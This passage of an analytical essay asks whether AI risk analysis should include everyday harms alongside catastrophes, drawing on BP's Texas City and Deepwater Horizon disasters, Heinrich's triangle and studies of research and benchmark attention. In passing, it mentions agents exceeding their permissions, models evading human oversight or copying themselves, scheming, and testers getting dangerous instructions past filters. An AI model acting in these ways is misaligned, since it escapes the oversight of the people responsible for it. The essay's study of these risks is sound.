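Kasirzadeh's third premise is the most disputed. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100 points and AI removes three points a year. If institutions restore two points a year, resilience falls to 50 after 50 years, but if they can restore four, it stays close to 100. Nobody has measured how fast AI reduces resilience or how fast institutions can restore it.

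Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline leave out most of the ways societies correct problems. In these scenarios, feedback loops make things worse, while people hardly organise, strike or vote for different policies. Yet workers have pushed back against new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

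This is a good objection to the idea of a steady decline into collapse, but it somewhat overstates what Kasirzadeh leaves out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that contains damage. Resistance may also add to the danger. Jedlička expects that AI could cause serious social conflict, and a society in open conflict might respond worse to a pandemic than one in quiet decline. Adaptation therefore makes a steady decline into collapse less likely, but the overall danger could still be large.

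Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the spread and economic disruption of COVID-19. But societies recovered from the pandemic well enough to keep functioning, so it better supports the claim that shocks spread than the claim that they become irreversible.

She answers the objection that accumulation is too complex to track by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She leaves the thresholds, dynamic models and early-warning signals for future research. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their comparisons speculative and largely set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so even the direction of the net effect is uncertain. A chain of events leading from frequent harms to catastrophe may be very unlikely even if each link is believable.

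### Which everyday harms are worth a catastrophe analyst's time

The link between an everyday harm and a catastrophe is useful to an analyst if learning more about the harm would change either the estimated risk of the catastrophe or the choice of safeguards. This is clearly true of an agent that exceeds its permissions, because the analyst can study the behaviour now, while the stakes are low. It is also true when the two share a cause, though the analyst may learn more from investigating 20 cases closely than from counting 20,000. The company can also try out a fix for the shared cause and see within weeks whether flattery has declined, but it would still have to test the safety reviewer separately.

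To test whether frequent harms accumulate into a catastrophe, an analyst needs measurements of many people and institutions over several years. The complaints one company receives would add little, so the work suits governments and independent researchers better. Funding it is reasonable even if the probability of such a catastrophe is low, but an unmeasured chain of harms does not prove that every social harm is an existential threat.

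Drug errors that come from gaps in the model's medical knowledge mostly fail the test. Correcting them would do nothing to stop spies from stealing the model, and teaching the model more biology might make it more useful to the spies. The company should still correct the errors, because they injure people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whether or not the harm is catastrophic. On that view, preventing a patient's internal bleeding can be justified without linking it to human extinction.

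## Industries that used one safety programme for small and large accidents

Companies that run oil refineries and drilling rigs have to prevent both small, frequent accidents and rare disasters. Their engineers distinguish *personal safety* from *process safety*. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cut hands and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, which can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby.

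Managers can learn little about process safety from a good record on personal safety, because the two kinds of accident mostly have different immediate causes and need different controls. Gloves and handrails prevent injuries, while pipe inspections and working alarms prevent explosions. Suppose a refinery neglects its pipes until the yearly chance of an explosion rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. It will still probably have no explosion that year, and a handrail campaign could bring its injury rate to a record low in the same year.

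### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and the high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of whom were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

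The refinery's managers had measured safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of reportable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. BP counted a death as one injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches. In the bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, cost accounted for half of the total and safety for a tenth, and the injury rate was the only safety measure.

| Measure at Texas City | What happened to it | Part of the bonus? |
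|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 | Yes |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |
| Process safety tasks completed on time | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | BP dropped it in 2003 |

The manager in charge of process safety pointed out that the last figure had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula. The first row nevertheless reassured senior executives. One vice president told investigators that they had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because injury rates had improved. Three workers had died at the site in 2004, but six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 "may be the best ever".

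Smaller versions of the accident had also happened many times at the refinery. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack eight times. Three of those releases did not appear in any BP database, and the refinery's owners investigated at most two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups.

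People at the refinery knew it was dangerous. In August 2004, the process safety manager warned colleagues that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare. Later that year, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found that workers were unusually afraid of a catastrophe, and that some thought managers worried too much about seat belts. According to a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 18 months.

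BP then commissioned an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to review all five of its American refineries. The Baker panel, whose members included Nancy Leveson, found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that other companies had done the same.

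The panel also thought that most accidents of both kinds have their root causes in a company's management systems. A manager who ignores overdue repairs may cause a fall from a ladder or an explosion. A bad injury record could therefore be a reason to worry about explosions too, although a good record is only weak evidence that explosions are unlikely.

It is less clear that work on small accidents took resources away from preventing large ones, as the dilution argument predicts. BP ordered deep budget cuts in 1999 and again for 2005, and the official investigators blamed cost-cutting for much of the decline at Texas City. The money saved did not go to preventing small accidents. The Baker panel did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety. It did find that head office had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives, and that this may have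 weakened process safety. That finding is closer to dilution, but the strongest evidence from Texas City shows that good injury figures hid the danger from people who could have acted on it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, also overlooked this kind of risk because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. That was a sensible way to find unsafe ladders, but it directed inspectors away from a refinery with failing equipment and few injuries.

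### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean. Eleven workers died, and about four million barrels of oil and gas escaped. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that both companies had low injury rates, and that both measured and rewarded personal safety but gave process safety less attention.

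BP's report on its Gulf operations for 2009 listed no deaths, no injuries that kept its own staff off work, and very few such injuries among contractors. The report also had rows for overdue equipment inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no numbers in them. BP had apparently learned after Texas City that it should track these measures, but it did not do so.

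The report also had no row for *kicks*, in which oil or gas unexpectedly starts flowing into a well. A kick that the crew does not stop can become a blowout. Transocean recorded 71 kicks on its rigs worldwide in 2009. On 8 March 2010, the crew at Macondo responded late to one, and BP did not use its incident-reporting system to look for the underlying causes. On the day of the disaster, oil and gas flowed for almost an hour before anyone noticed.

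Transocean required every worker on the rig to submit a daily card describing safe or unsafe behaviour. The cards mostly concerned things that were easy to see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, because workers could not see hazards like a weak cement seal at the bottom of a well. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, a specialist's account, adds that visiting executives from both companies were discussing hand injuries and work at height while the crew carried out a risky pressure test on the well.

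The crew misread the test, and an emergency device on the sea floor failed to seal the well, so it would be unfair to blame these conversations for the blowout. But the executives had come to the rig to talk about safety, and by this account they spent the time on the kind of safety that was already going well.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many managers used a theory to justify relying on injury rates. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded that preventing less serious accidents would also reduce the major ones.

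Heinrich's evidence was weak. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a consultant complains that Heinrich relied on accident reports filled in by supervisors, who could have had their own reasons to blame workers. A more basic problem is that the triangle combines a descriptive claim with a predictive one, which Krause (2010) separates in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*. The descriptive claim, that severe injuries are rarer than mild ones, is plainly true in most workplaces. The predictive claim is that if a company cuts minor injuries by 20%, major ones will also fall by 20%, which does not follow from the first.

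Suppose a refinery has 300 minor injuries a year. Stairs and hand tools cause 200 of them and never kill anyone. Work on pressurised equipment causes the other 100 and occasionally kills. If the company halves the injuries from stairs and tools, its total falls by a third but no lives are saved. If it makes work on pressurised equipment twice as safe, the total falls by only a sixth, but deaths from that work should fall by about half. A manager whose bonus depends on the total would choose to reduce the injuries from stairs and tools. Krause thinks the triangle has led many organisations to put too much emphasis on less serious injuries in this way.

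The best evidence for Heinrich's safety triangle comes from American mines. In *The safety triangle*, an interview in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, the government statistician Patrick Yorio explains a study which found that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. Yorio calls the triangle useful but complicated. The result is plausible because small and large accidents in a mine often have the same cause. A falling rock or a reversing truck may bruise one miner and kill another. This is less true of a refinery, where twisted ankles and explosions usually have different causes.

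Near misses are harder to interpret than injuries because people choose whether to report them. Yorio also found that reported near misses rise after a death. Presumably workers become more alert or managers more willing to listen, so a rise may be a good sign. A low count can also be misleading. According to the 2005 business plan for Texas City, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

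The small events that would have been worth counting at Texas City and Macondo were early stages of the disasters themselves: a tower filled too high, a release from the stack, a kick noticed late. Heinrich's idea works better when restricted to such events. The American Petroleum Institute now uses a pyramid for process safety, with serious leaks at the top and weaknesses in safety systems lower down. It excludes ordinary injuries such as twisted ankles.

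### Separate rules, indicators and staff

Europe already had a separate law for major hazards. In 1976, a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982, and the current version dates from 2012. It covers sites that hold more than a set amount of dangerous substances. Whatever their injury rate, operators of these sites must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and those with the largest amounts must also write a safety report and an emergency plan.

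The United States followed with a process safety standard in 1992, so BP's Texas City refinery already had separate rules when it exploded. It also had a process safety manager with four coordinators, who kept separate indicators, but these measures did not prevent the explosion. BP left the indicators out of its managers' performance contracts, and after a merger in 1999 it reorganised the process safety staff so that they no longer reported to the refinery's senior leaders. OSHA had few inspectors trained to enforce the standard. In Europe, BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a series of serious incidents in 2000 even though the Seveso rules applied there.

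The reforms proposed after Texas City therefore concentrated on giving process safety more power. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel wanted executives to understand process safety and an independent monitor to report to BP's board for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for a member of BP's board to have experience in process safety.

The Baker panel also recommended using two types of indicator. *Lagging* indicators, such as the number of leaks, measure failures that have already happened. *Leading* indicators, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection, measure whether safeguards are in good order before a failure. The panel considered leading indicators especially important for process safety because major accidents are too rare and too varied for a company to learn enough by counting them.

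Evidence that these reforms worked is thin. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reported that federal investigators saw progress with major-accident indicators overseas and in American refining and chemicals, and wanted offshore drillers to follow. But wider use of indicators does not show that explosions became less frequent. BP's record is mixed at best. By 2010 it had a process for assessing major accident risks, but did not apply it to the Deepwater Horizon, which belonged to a contractor. In 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five that the Baker panel had reviewed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that fire with Texas City.

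The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also criticized the offshore rules that followed Macondo because they mainly require companies to complete certain activities, without requiring that the activities reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A company could satisfy such a rule with paperwork, much as staff at Texas City had marked safety checks as complete when nobody had done them.

Even a very successful reform would be hard to detect from disaster counts alone. Suppose a country has 150 refineries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year. It can expect 1.5 disasters in ten years, and has about a 22% chance of none. If a new law halves the risk, the chance of a disaster-free decade rises to about 47%. Such a decade is only about twice as likely with the law as without it, so it would be weak evidence that the law works. The country could learn more, and sooner, by checking whether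 overdue inspections and leaks had declined.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the most direct case that AI developers should learn from industrial disasters. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They draw on Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and other cases, though not on refineries. They argue that such disasters are seldom freak events, because people usually knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act on it. They identify six "unlearned lessons":

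- Organisations underestimate risks.
- They reward people for growth and speed.
- They are always in a rush.
- They discourage bad news.
- They assume that safe components make a safe system.
- They leave operators or users to take the blame.

Most of these would apply to Texas City. Kroll and colleagues also see them in AI companies, where teams may treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety, or hurry a release because a competitor is about to launch. In one of their examples, which closely resembles BP's mistake, an American healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients' care had cost less for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but had chosen a measure that hid it.

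The hypothetical chatbot company could make the same mistake if its managers inferred from a fall in complaints that the service was unlikely to help with a pathogen. A better set of indicators would distinguish the two, as a refinery should:

| | Refinery | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent small harm | A worker slips on the stairs | A user complains about wrong medical advice |
| Small version of the disaster | The tower fills too high but does not overflow | A tester gets dangerous instructions past the filter |
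| Neglected safeguard | An alarm is overdue for inspection | The command that shuts down an agent is overdue for a test |

The comparison with AI is weaker where it depends on knowing the hazards. Refinery engineers know which substances burn, how much each tank holds and roughly how far a blast would reach. They also have records, such as the 607 losses of containment at Texas City in one year. An AI developer may not know what a new model can do until months after its release, and has no past catastrophe to study for the small events that come first. It might track failures of its filter for years and then suffer a disaster because someone stole the model. Attackers add a further difficulty because, unlike corrosion, they look for the parts of a system that nobody monitors.

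In another respect, small incidents may be more informative for AI than for refineries. A refinery's stairs and towers are separate, but the same AI model may answer a question about painkillers and run an agent with access to a company's servers. Some everyday failures could therefore share a cause with a catastrophe or be an early sign of one. Others, like many errors about drugs, are probably as irrelevant to catastrophic risk as twisted ankles are in a refinery.

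Another problem is that studying disasters alone cannot show how much each bad habit raises the risk, because many companies rush and discourage bad news without ever having a disaster. Kroll and colleagues partly make up for this by drawing on research into organisations that stay safe despite unreliable equipment. Unlike BP, these organisations tend to investigate small irregularities and value maintenance.

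Kroll and colleagues reject discussions of risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when these distract from the systems people use now. Their complaint is reasonable when a scenario has no connection to any real system, but a hypothetical disaster seems worth considering if analysts can trace a path to it from a system that exists or that a company is about to build. The process safety staff at Texas City were right to worry about a disaster like the 2005 explosion while it was still hypothetical. If the concern is that a model might help someone with a pathogen, analysts can at least try to trace the path by testing the model.

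Having someone to raise the alarm is of limited use if that person has no power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their dissent was not sincere, and add that even a sincere critic needs information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The process safety manager at Texas City was sincere and well informed, and warned managers seven months before the explosion. An analyst at an AI company who correctly predicts a catastrophe but cannot delay a release would be in a similar position.

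## Does a broad scope weaken attention to catastrophes?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would prefer to keep everyday harms out of the analysis, because they expect those harms to use up the time. This dilution argument has four premises:

1. Analysts have limited time.
2. Widening an analysis beyond catastrophes adds mainly frequent harms.
3. When one list contains both kinds of harm, the frequent ones win most of the effort, because they come with data, people who complain and quick results.
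4. What analysts learn from frequent harms does not make up for the time taken from catastrophes.

If all four are true, a company that widens its analysis will do less to prevent catastrophes. Texas City only partly supports this argument. Low injury rates hid the danger there, but budget cuts contributed more to the disaster.

### How well the premises hold up

Analysts' time is limited in any given week, but a company can hire more analysts. The chatbot company's legal and customer-service departments might pay for them if the analysis covered lawsuits and complaints. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about public debate, where attention and resources are not always zero-sum.

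Attention to catastrophes should therefore be measured by the total hours spent on them, not by their share of the team's time. Suppose five analysts work only on catastrophes, and a broader scope doubles the team. If the larger team spends 60% of its time on catastrophes, that is equivalent to six full-time analysts. If it spends 40%, that is equivalent to only four. The lower figure may be more realistic, because a department that pays for analysts will expect them to work on its own problems.

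A broad scope can reveal catastrophes that a narrow team would miss, though it also adds many frequent harms, as the hiking app's 1,159 hazards suggest. A team that begins with "attacks that kill thousands" has no reason to look at the database of drug interactions that hundreds of hospitals share. The Delphi panel saw a real chance of catastrophe in some risks that most people would call everyday harms, such as false information, though its definition of catastrophe included large financial losses.

 

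*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) gives some support to the claim that frequent harms get more of the effort. It suggests that companies and researchers concentrate on certain risks because regulations cover them, customers notice them, or researchers can test for them quickly and publish the results. An abusive reply, for instance, is visible on the screen, and a classifier can flag it. The paper does not test these explanations.

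But their main example counts against a simple version of the premise. They worry that millions of users could lose skills by relying on chatbots or become addicted to them. In 2025, they found only ten papers on such cognitive and mental health problems among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences. These harms may be very common, but they develop slowly and are hard to measure. Effort seems to go to whatever is easy to test or legally required. This usually favours drug errors over pathogens, but it could favour pathogens if a law required tests for them.

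Whether studying frequent harms is worth the effort depends on which ones analysts choose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both appear in their training data. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, see a similar overlap between explaining a model's decisions to the people affected and examining its inner workings for signs of danger. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analysed 3,555 papers, found that researchers on both kinds of harm worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, though sharing these concerns doesn't mean that either group learns much from the other.

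A team that widens its scope may spend less time on catastrophes and still learn more about them, if its work on frequent harms is informative enough. Suppose a team spends 200 hours a week on catastrophes. After widening its scope, it has 300 hours, with 120 for catastrophes and 180 for frequent harms. To make up for the 80 lost hours, it must learn at least 44% as much about catastrophes from an hour on frequent harms as from an hour spent on catastrophes directly (80 ÷ 180). For most drug errors, that share is probably close to zero. For agents that exceed their permissions, it could be above 100%, because analysts can study real cases. The 200th hour on catastrophes is also probably less useful than the first, which somewhat favors the broad scope.

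### The opposite complaint

Critics of AI safety more often complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Roytburg and Miller summarise this *distraction argument* as the claim that attention to improbable disasters takes money, talent and concern away from present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

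Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the field of AI safety has shifted political attention away from racism and other harms to the public. They quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct.

The dilution and distraction arguments both assume that attention is limited, but they differ on which harms get it. Both could be right about different people. Newspaper readers may hear mostly about extinction while a company's analysts spend the week on drug errors.

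Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument premise by premise. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies keep the discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

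They found little evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominated debates about tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down. And California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. (That example has aged badly, since he signed SB 53 the following year.)

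They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the question because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development. Their analysis also mostly shows that critics have not proved their case, which does not rule out distraction. The dilution argument is also unproven by the same standard.

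### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the three treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

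Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| Effect of reading about existential risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
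|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harms. The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that about three would look significant by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051).

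The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The paper's title is also a little stronger than its results. Hoes describes them more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

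The experiments cannot show how institutions behave, because participants did not have to trade one concern against another. Someone can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a company's analyst who spends a week on drug errors cannot spend the same week on pathogens. The article's regressions also test only the effect of headlines about existential risk, whereas the dilution argument is that reading about present harms makes people care less about catastrophes.

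### Should catastrophe define the field?

The dispute also affects what counts as "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two definitions of the field. The *Safety Conception* includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, while the *Catastrophic Conception* is concerned only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They think the choice affects which projects get funding and which experts governments consult.

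Supporters of the wide definition give several reasons for it. Much of what safety researchers already do, such as studying how models work inside, applies to present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Researchers can also check their results more easily on systems that exist. Under the narrow definition, they would have to argue that each result will carry over to future systems, and in practice only those who already accept the narrow view would bother. Two teams could then run similar experiments, but only one would count as doing safety research. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes to appear responsible while resisting regulation of its current products.

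Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that catastrophes would lose priority. They reply that catastrophes would lose only their automatic priority. If work on pathogens prevents more harm than work on drug errors, a field that judges projects on merit will still put pathogens first. They suspect that work on catastrophes does not have more merit, so part of their disagreement with the narrow view is about how large the risks are.

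A defender of the narrow definition could reply that people can't judge the merits evenly. Suppose an hour spent on drug errors prevents 10 units of harm, and everyone can see the benefit in the complaints. An hour spent on pathogens prevents 15, but managers halve that estimate because no data supports it. They will compare 10 with 7.5 and choose drug errors every week. A rule that favours catastrophes would correct this bias, even though the rule looks arbitrary.

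A defender of a narrow scope could add that companies already have a reason to fix everyday errors, which annoy their customers. They have less reason to prevent a pandemic, because most of its victims would not be customers, so outside researchers and charities may do more good by working on such neglected risks. A group responsible only for catastrophes also can't cite a fall in drug errors as a success.

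In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives another reason to treat catastrophes differently. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price regards that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity.

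Someone could use this principle to demand attention for any fantasy that was terrible enough. Price replies that expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But Price wants researchers to study both kinds of risk together, so the principle supports giving catastrophes attention but not excluding everything else from the field.

The argument about biased judgement seems the strongest of these. It shows why a company might protect some analysts' time from daily complaints, but a company can do that and still treat drug errors as a safety problem. The argument about markets is weaker, since companies have little commercial reason to stop customers from relying too much on a chatbot. A field limited to catastrophes would also have to agree on a threshold for them, and the published thresholds differ enormously.

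### Counting papers, tests and company documents

A decline in attention to catastrophes might be visible in what researchers publish. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7%, and their number grew from 318 a year to 1,213 because the conferences grew. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety research had not expanded.

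Of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about scheming, biological risks, testing for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist. This supports dilution less strongly than it appears to. Another 761 papers were about how models work inside and 422 were about *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and some of that work could help prevent a catastrophe. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities may appear.

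Everyday harms also received little attention. Only 11% of the safety papers included even one sentence about harm to people or social groups, and most dealt with the model itself. If researchers in this field are diverting effort from catastrophes, that effort seems to be going mainly to general technical work.

Such counts depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers over the whole period. Roytburg and Miller, who used a wider definition of safety and many of the same conferences, found nearly equal numbers: 44.6% of 6,442 papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and the rest were mixed. They also found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers from the same field. Most researchers apparently specialise already, so a wider definition of safety might not change what many of them do. *AI Safety for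 Everyone* (2025) found a broad range of motives in the safety literature, which contradicts the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on bias came only from universities. Just 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion. This suggests that frequent harms do not automatically get the most attention, at least in published research. Papers are an incomplete measure of attention, though, because a company may fix thousands of bad medical answers without publishing anything about them.

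The coverage of AI benchmarks seems to support the dilution argument. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the risks in the EU's code of practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

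The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. About 59% of the questions came from a general-knowledge exam and 30% from a test of social bias. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that their own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort, since one supervised trial to test whether novices can complete a laboratory task may take more effort than 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

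More recent work has found tests that do cover catastrophes. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combined samples from 19 public benchmarks to cover the four main risks in the EU code, including loss of control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that six of 40 benchmarks mainly test autonomy and control. None of the 40 tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space. Such a test would be useful for an ordinary office assistant as well as for a system that could do great damage.

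Company documents discuss both everyday harms and catastrophes. Chalkidis and Søgaard ran a keyword search on technical reports for seven families of models from 2022 to 2025. The reports covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Widening the list of harms evidently did not stop companies from discussing catastrophes, but a keyword search cannot show how much work companies did on each harm.

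The policies that set out when a company must act are narrower. According to Silva and Oduro, most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. These policies show what the companies have promised to do about catastrophes, but they don't show how many people work on them.

Data on staffing and budgets would be much better evidence, because the dilution argument is that a broader scope leaves analysts fewer hours for catastrophes. None of these studies measured either. A company could help by publishing how many hours its analysts spent on each hazard in the year before and the year after it widened its scope, though a new law or a more capable model in the same year could explain any change.

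### A direct test

An experiment could separate the effect of scope from other factors. Researchers would recruit teams of three, each with one person who knows safety engineering, one who knows AI and one who knows security. They would pair teams with similar experience, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the narrow scope. That team would look only for ways the system could contribute to at least 1,000 deaths or comparable damage to society. The other would look for any serious loss to anyone, explicitly including catastrophes.

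Both teams would analyse the same chatbot for 60 hours over several weeks, using the same method and documents. Each morning, they would also receive a batch of realistic user complaints, to create the pressure that is supposed to dilute attention to catastrophes.

The researchers would plant 20 routes to catastrophe in the documents, such as a shared drug database that nobody checks or an agent whose access nobody can revoke. Software would record the time each team spent on each hazard. An assistant would then remove everything about smaller harms from the teams' reports to keep the judges from guessing a team's scope. The judges would score the catastrophic scenarios, including plausible ones the researchers had not planted, and rate the proposed safeguards.

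| Result for the broad teams, compared with the narrow teams | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours on catastrophes, fewer scenarios found | Dilution |
| Fewer hours, but as many scenarios or more | Work on frequent harms repaid the time, or the extra hours were of little use |
| Similar hours, similar scenarios | Frequent harms did not take over |
| Similar hours, fewer scenarios | Switching between kinds of harm made the work worse |

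Suppose narrow teams find an average of 10 planted scenarios, with a standard deviation of 3, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 8. If matched teams' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the researchers need about 18 pairs, or 36 teams. This would take 6,480 hours of expert work, which is expensive but affordable for a government or a large AI company. A further group with the broad scope and 90 hours could show whether extra staff would make up for any loss.

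The researchers could plant only scenarios they had thought of, so the test would provide little evidence about catastrophes nobody has imagined. Several weeks of artificial complaints would also put less pressure on analysts than years of real ones, with managers asking each quarter why the number has not fallen. If broad teams neglected catastrophes even under these conditions, a company would have good reason to expect worse in practice. If they did not, the company would still need to check how its own analysts spend their hours.

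## Ways of dividing the work in law and in companies

A company that has to deal with both drug errors and pathogens can divide the work in three ways:

- With a *single ranking*, one team analyses every hazard and puts them all in one order of priority.
- With *separate analyses*, one team looks only for catastrophes and another looks for everything else.
- With a *shared search*, everyone looks for hazards together. Each hazard then goes to a catastrophe team or an everyday team, and the two have their own staff, rankings and limits.

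A single ranking is good for hazards that are hard to classify. For example, a drug database shared by hundreds of hospitals gets onto the list even if nobody can say which kind of harm it could cause. But a potential catastrophe with poor data could rank thirtieth, behind problems that customers complain about every day.

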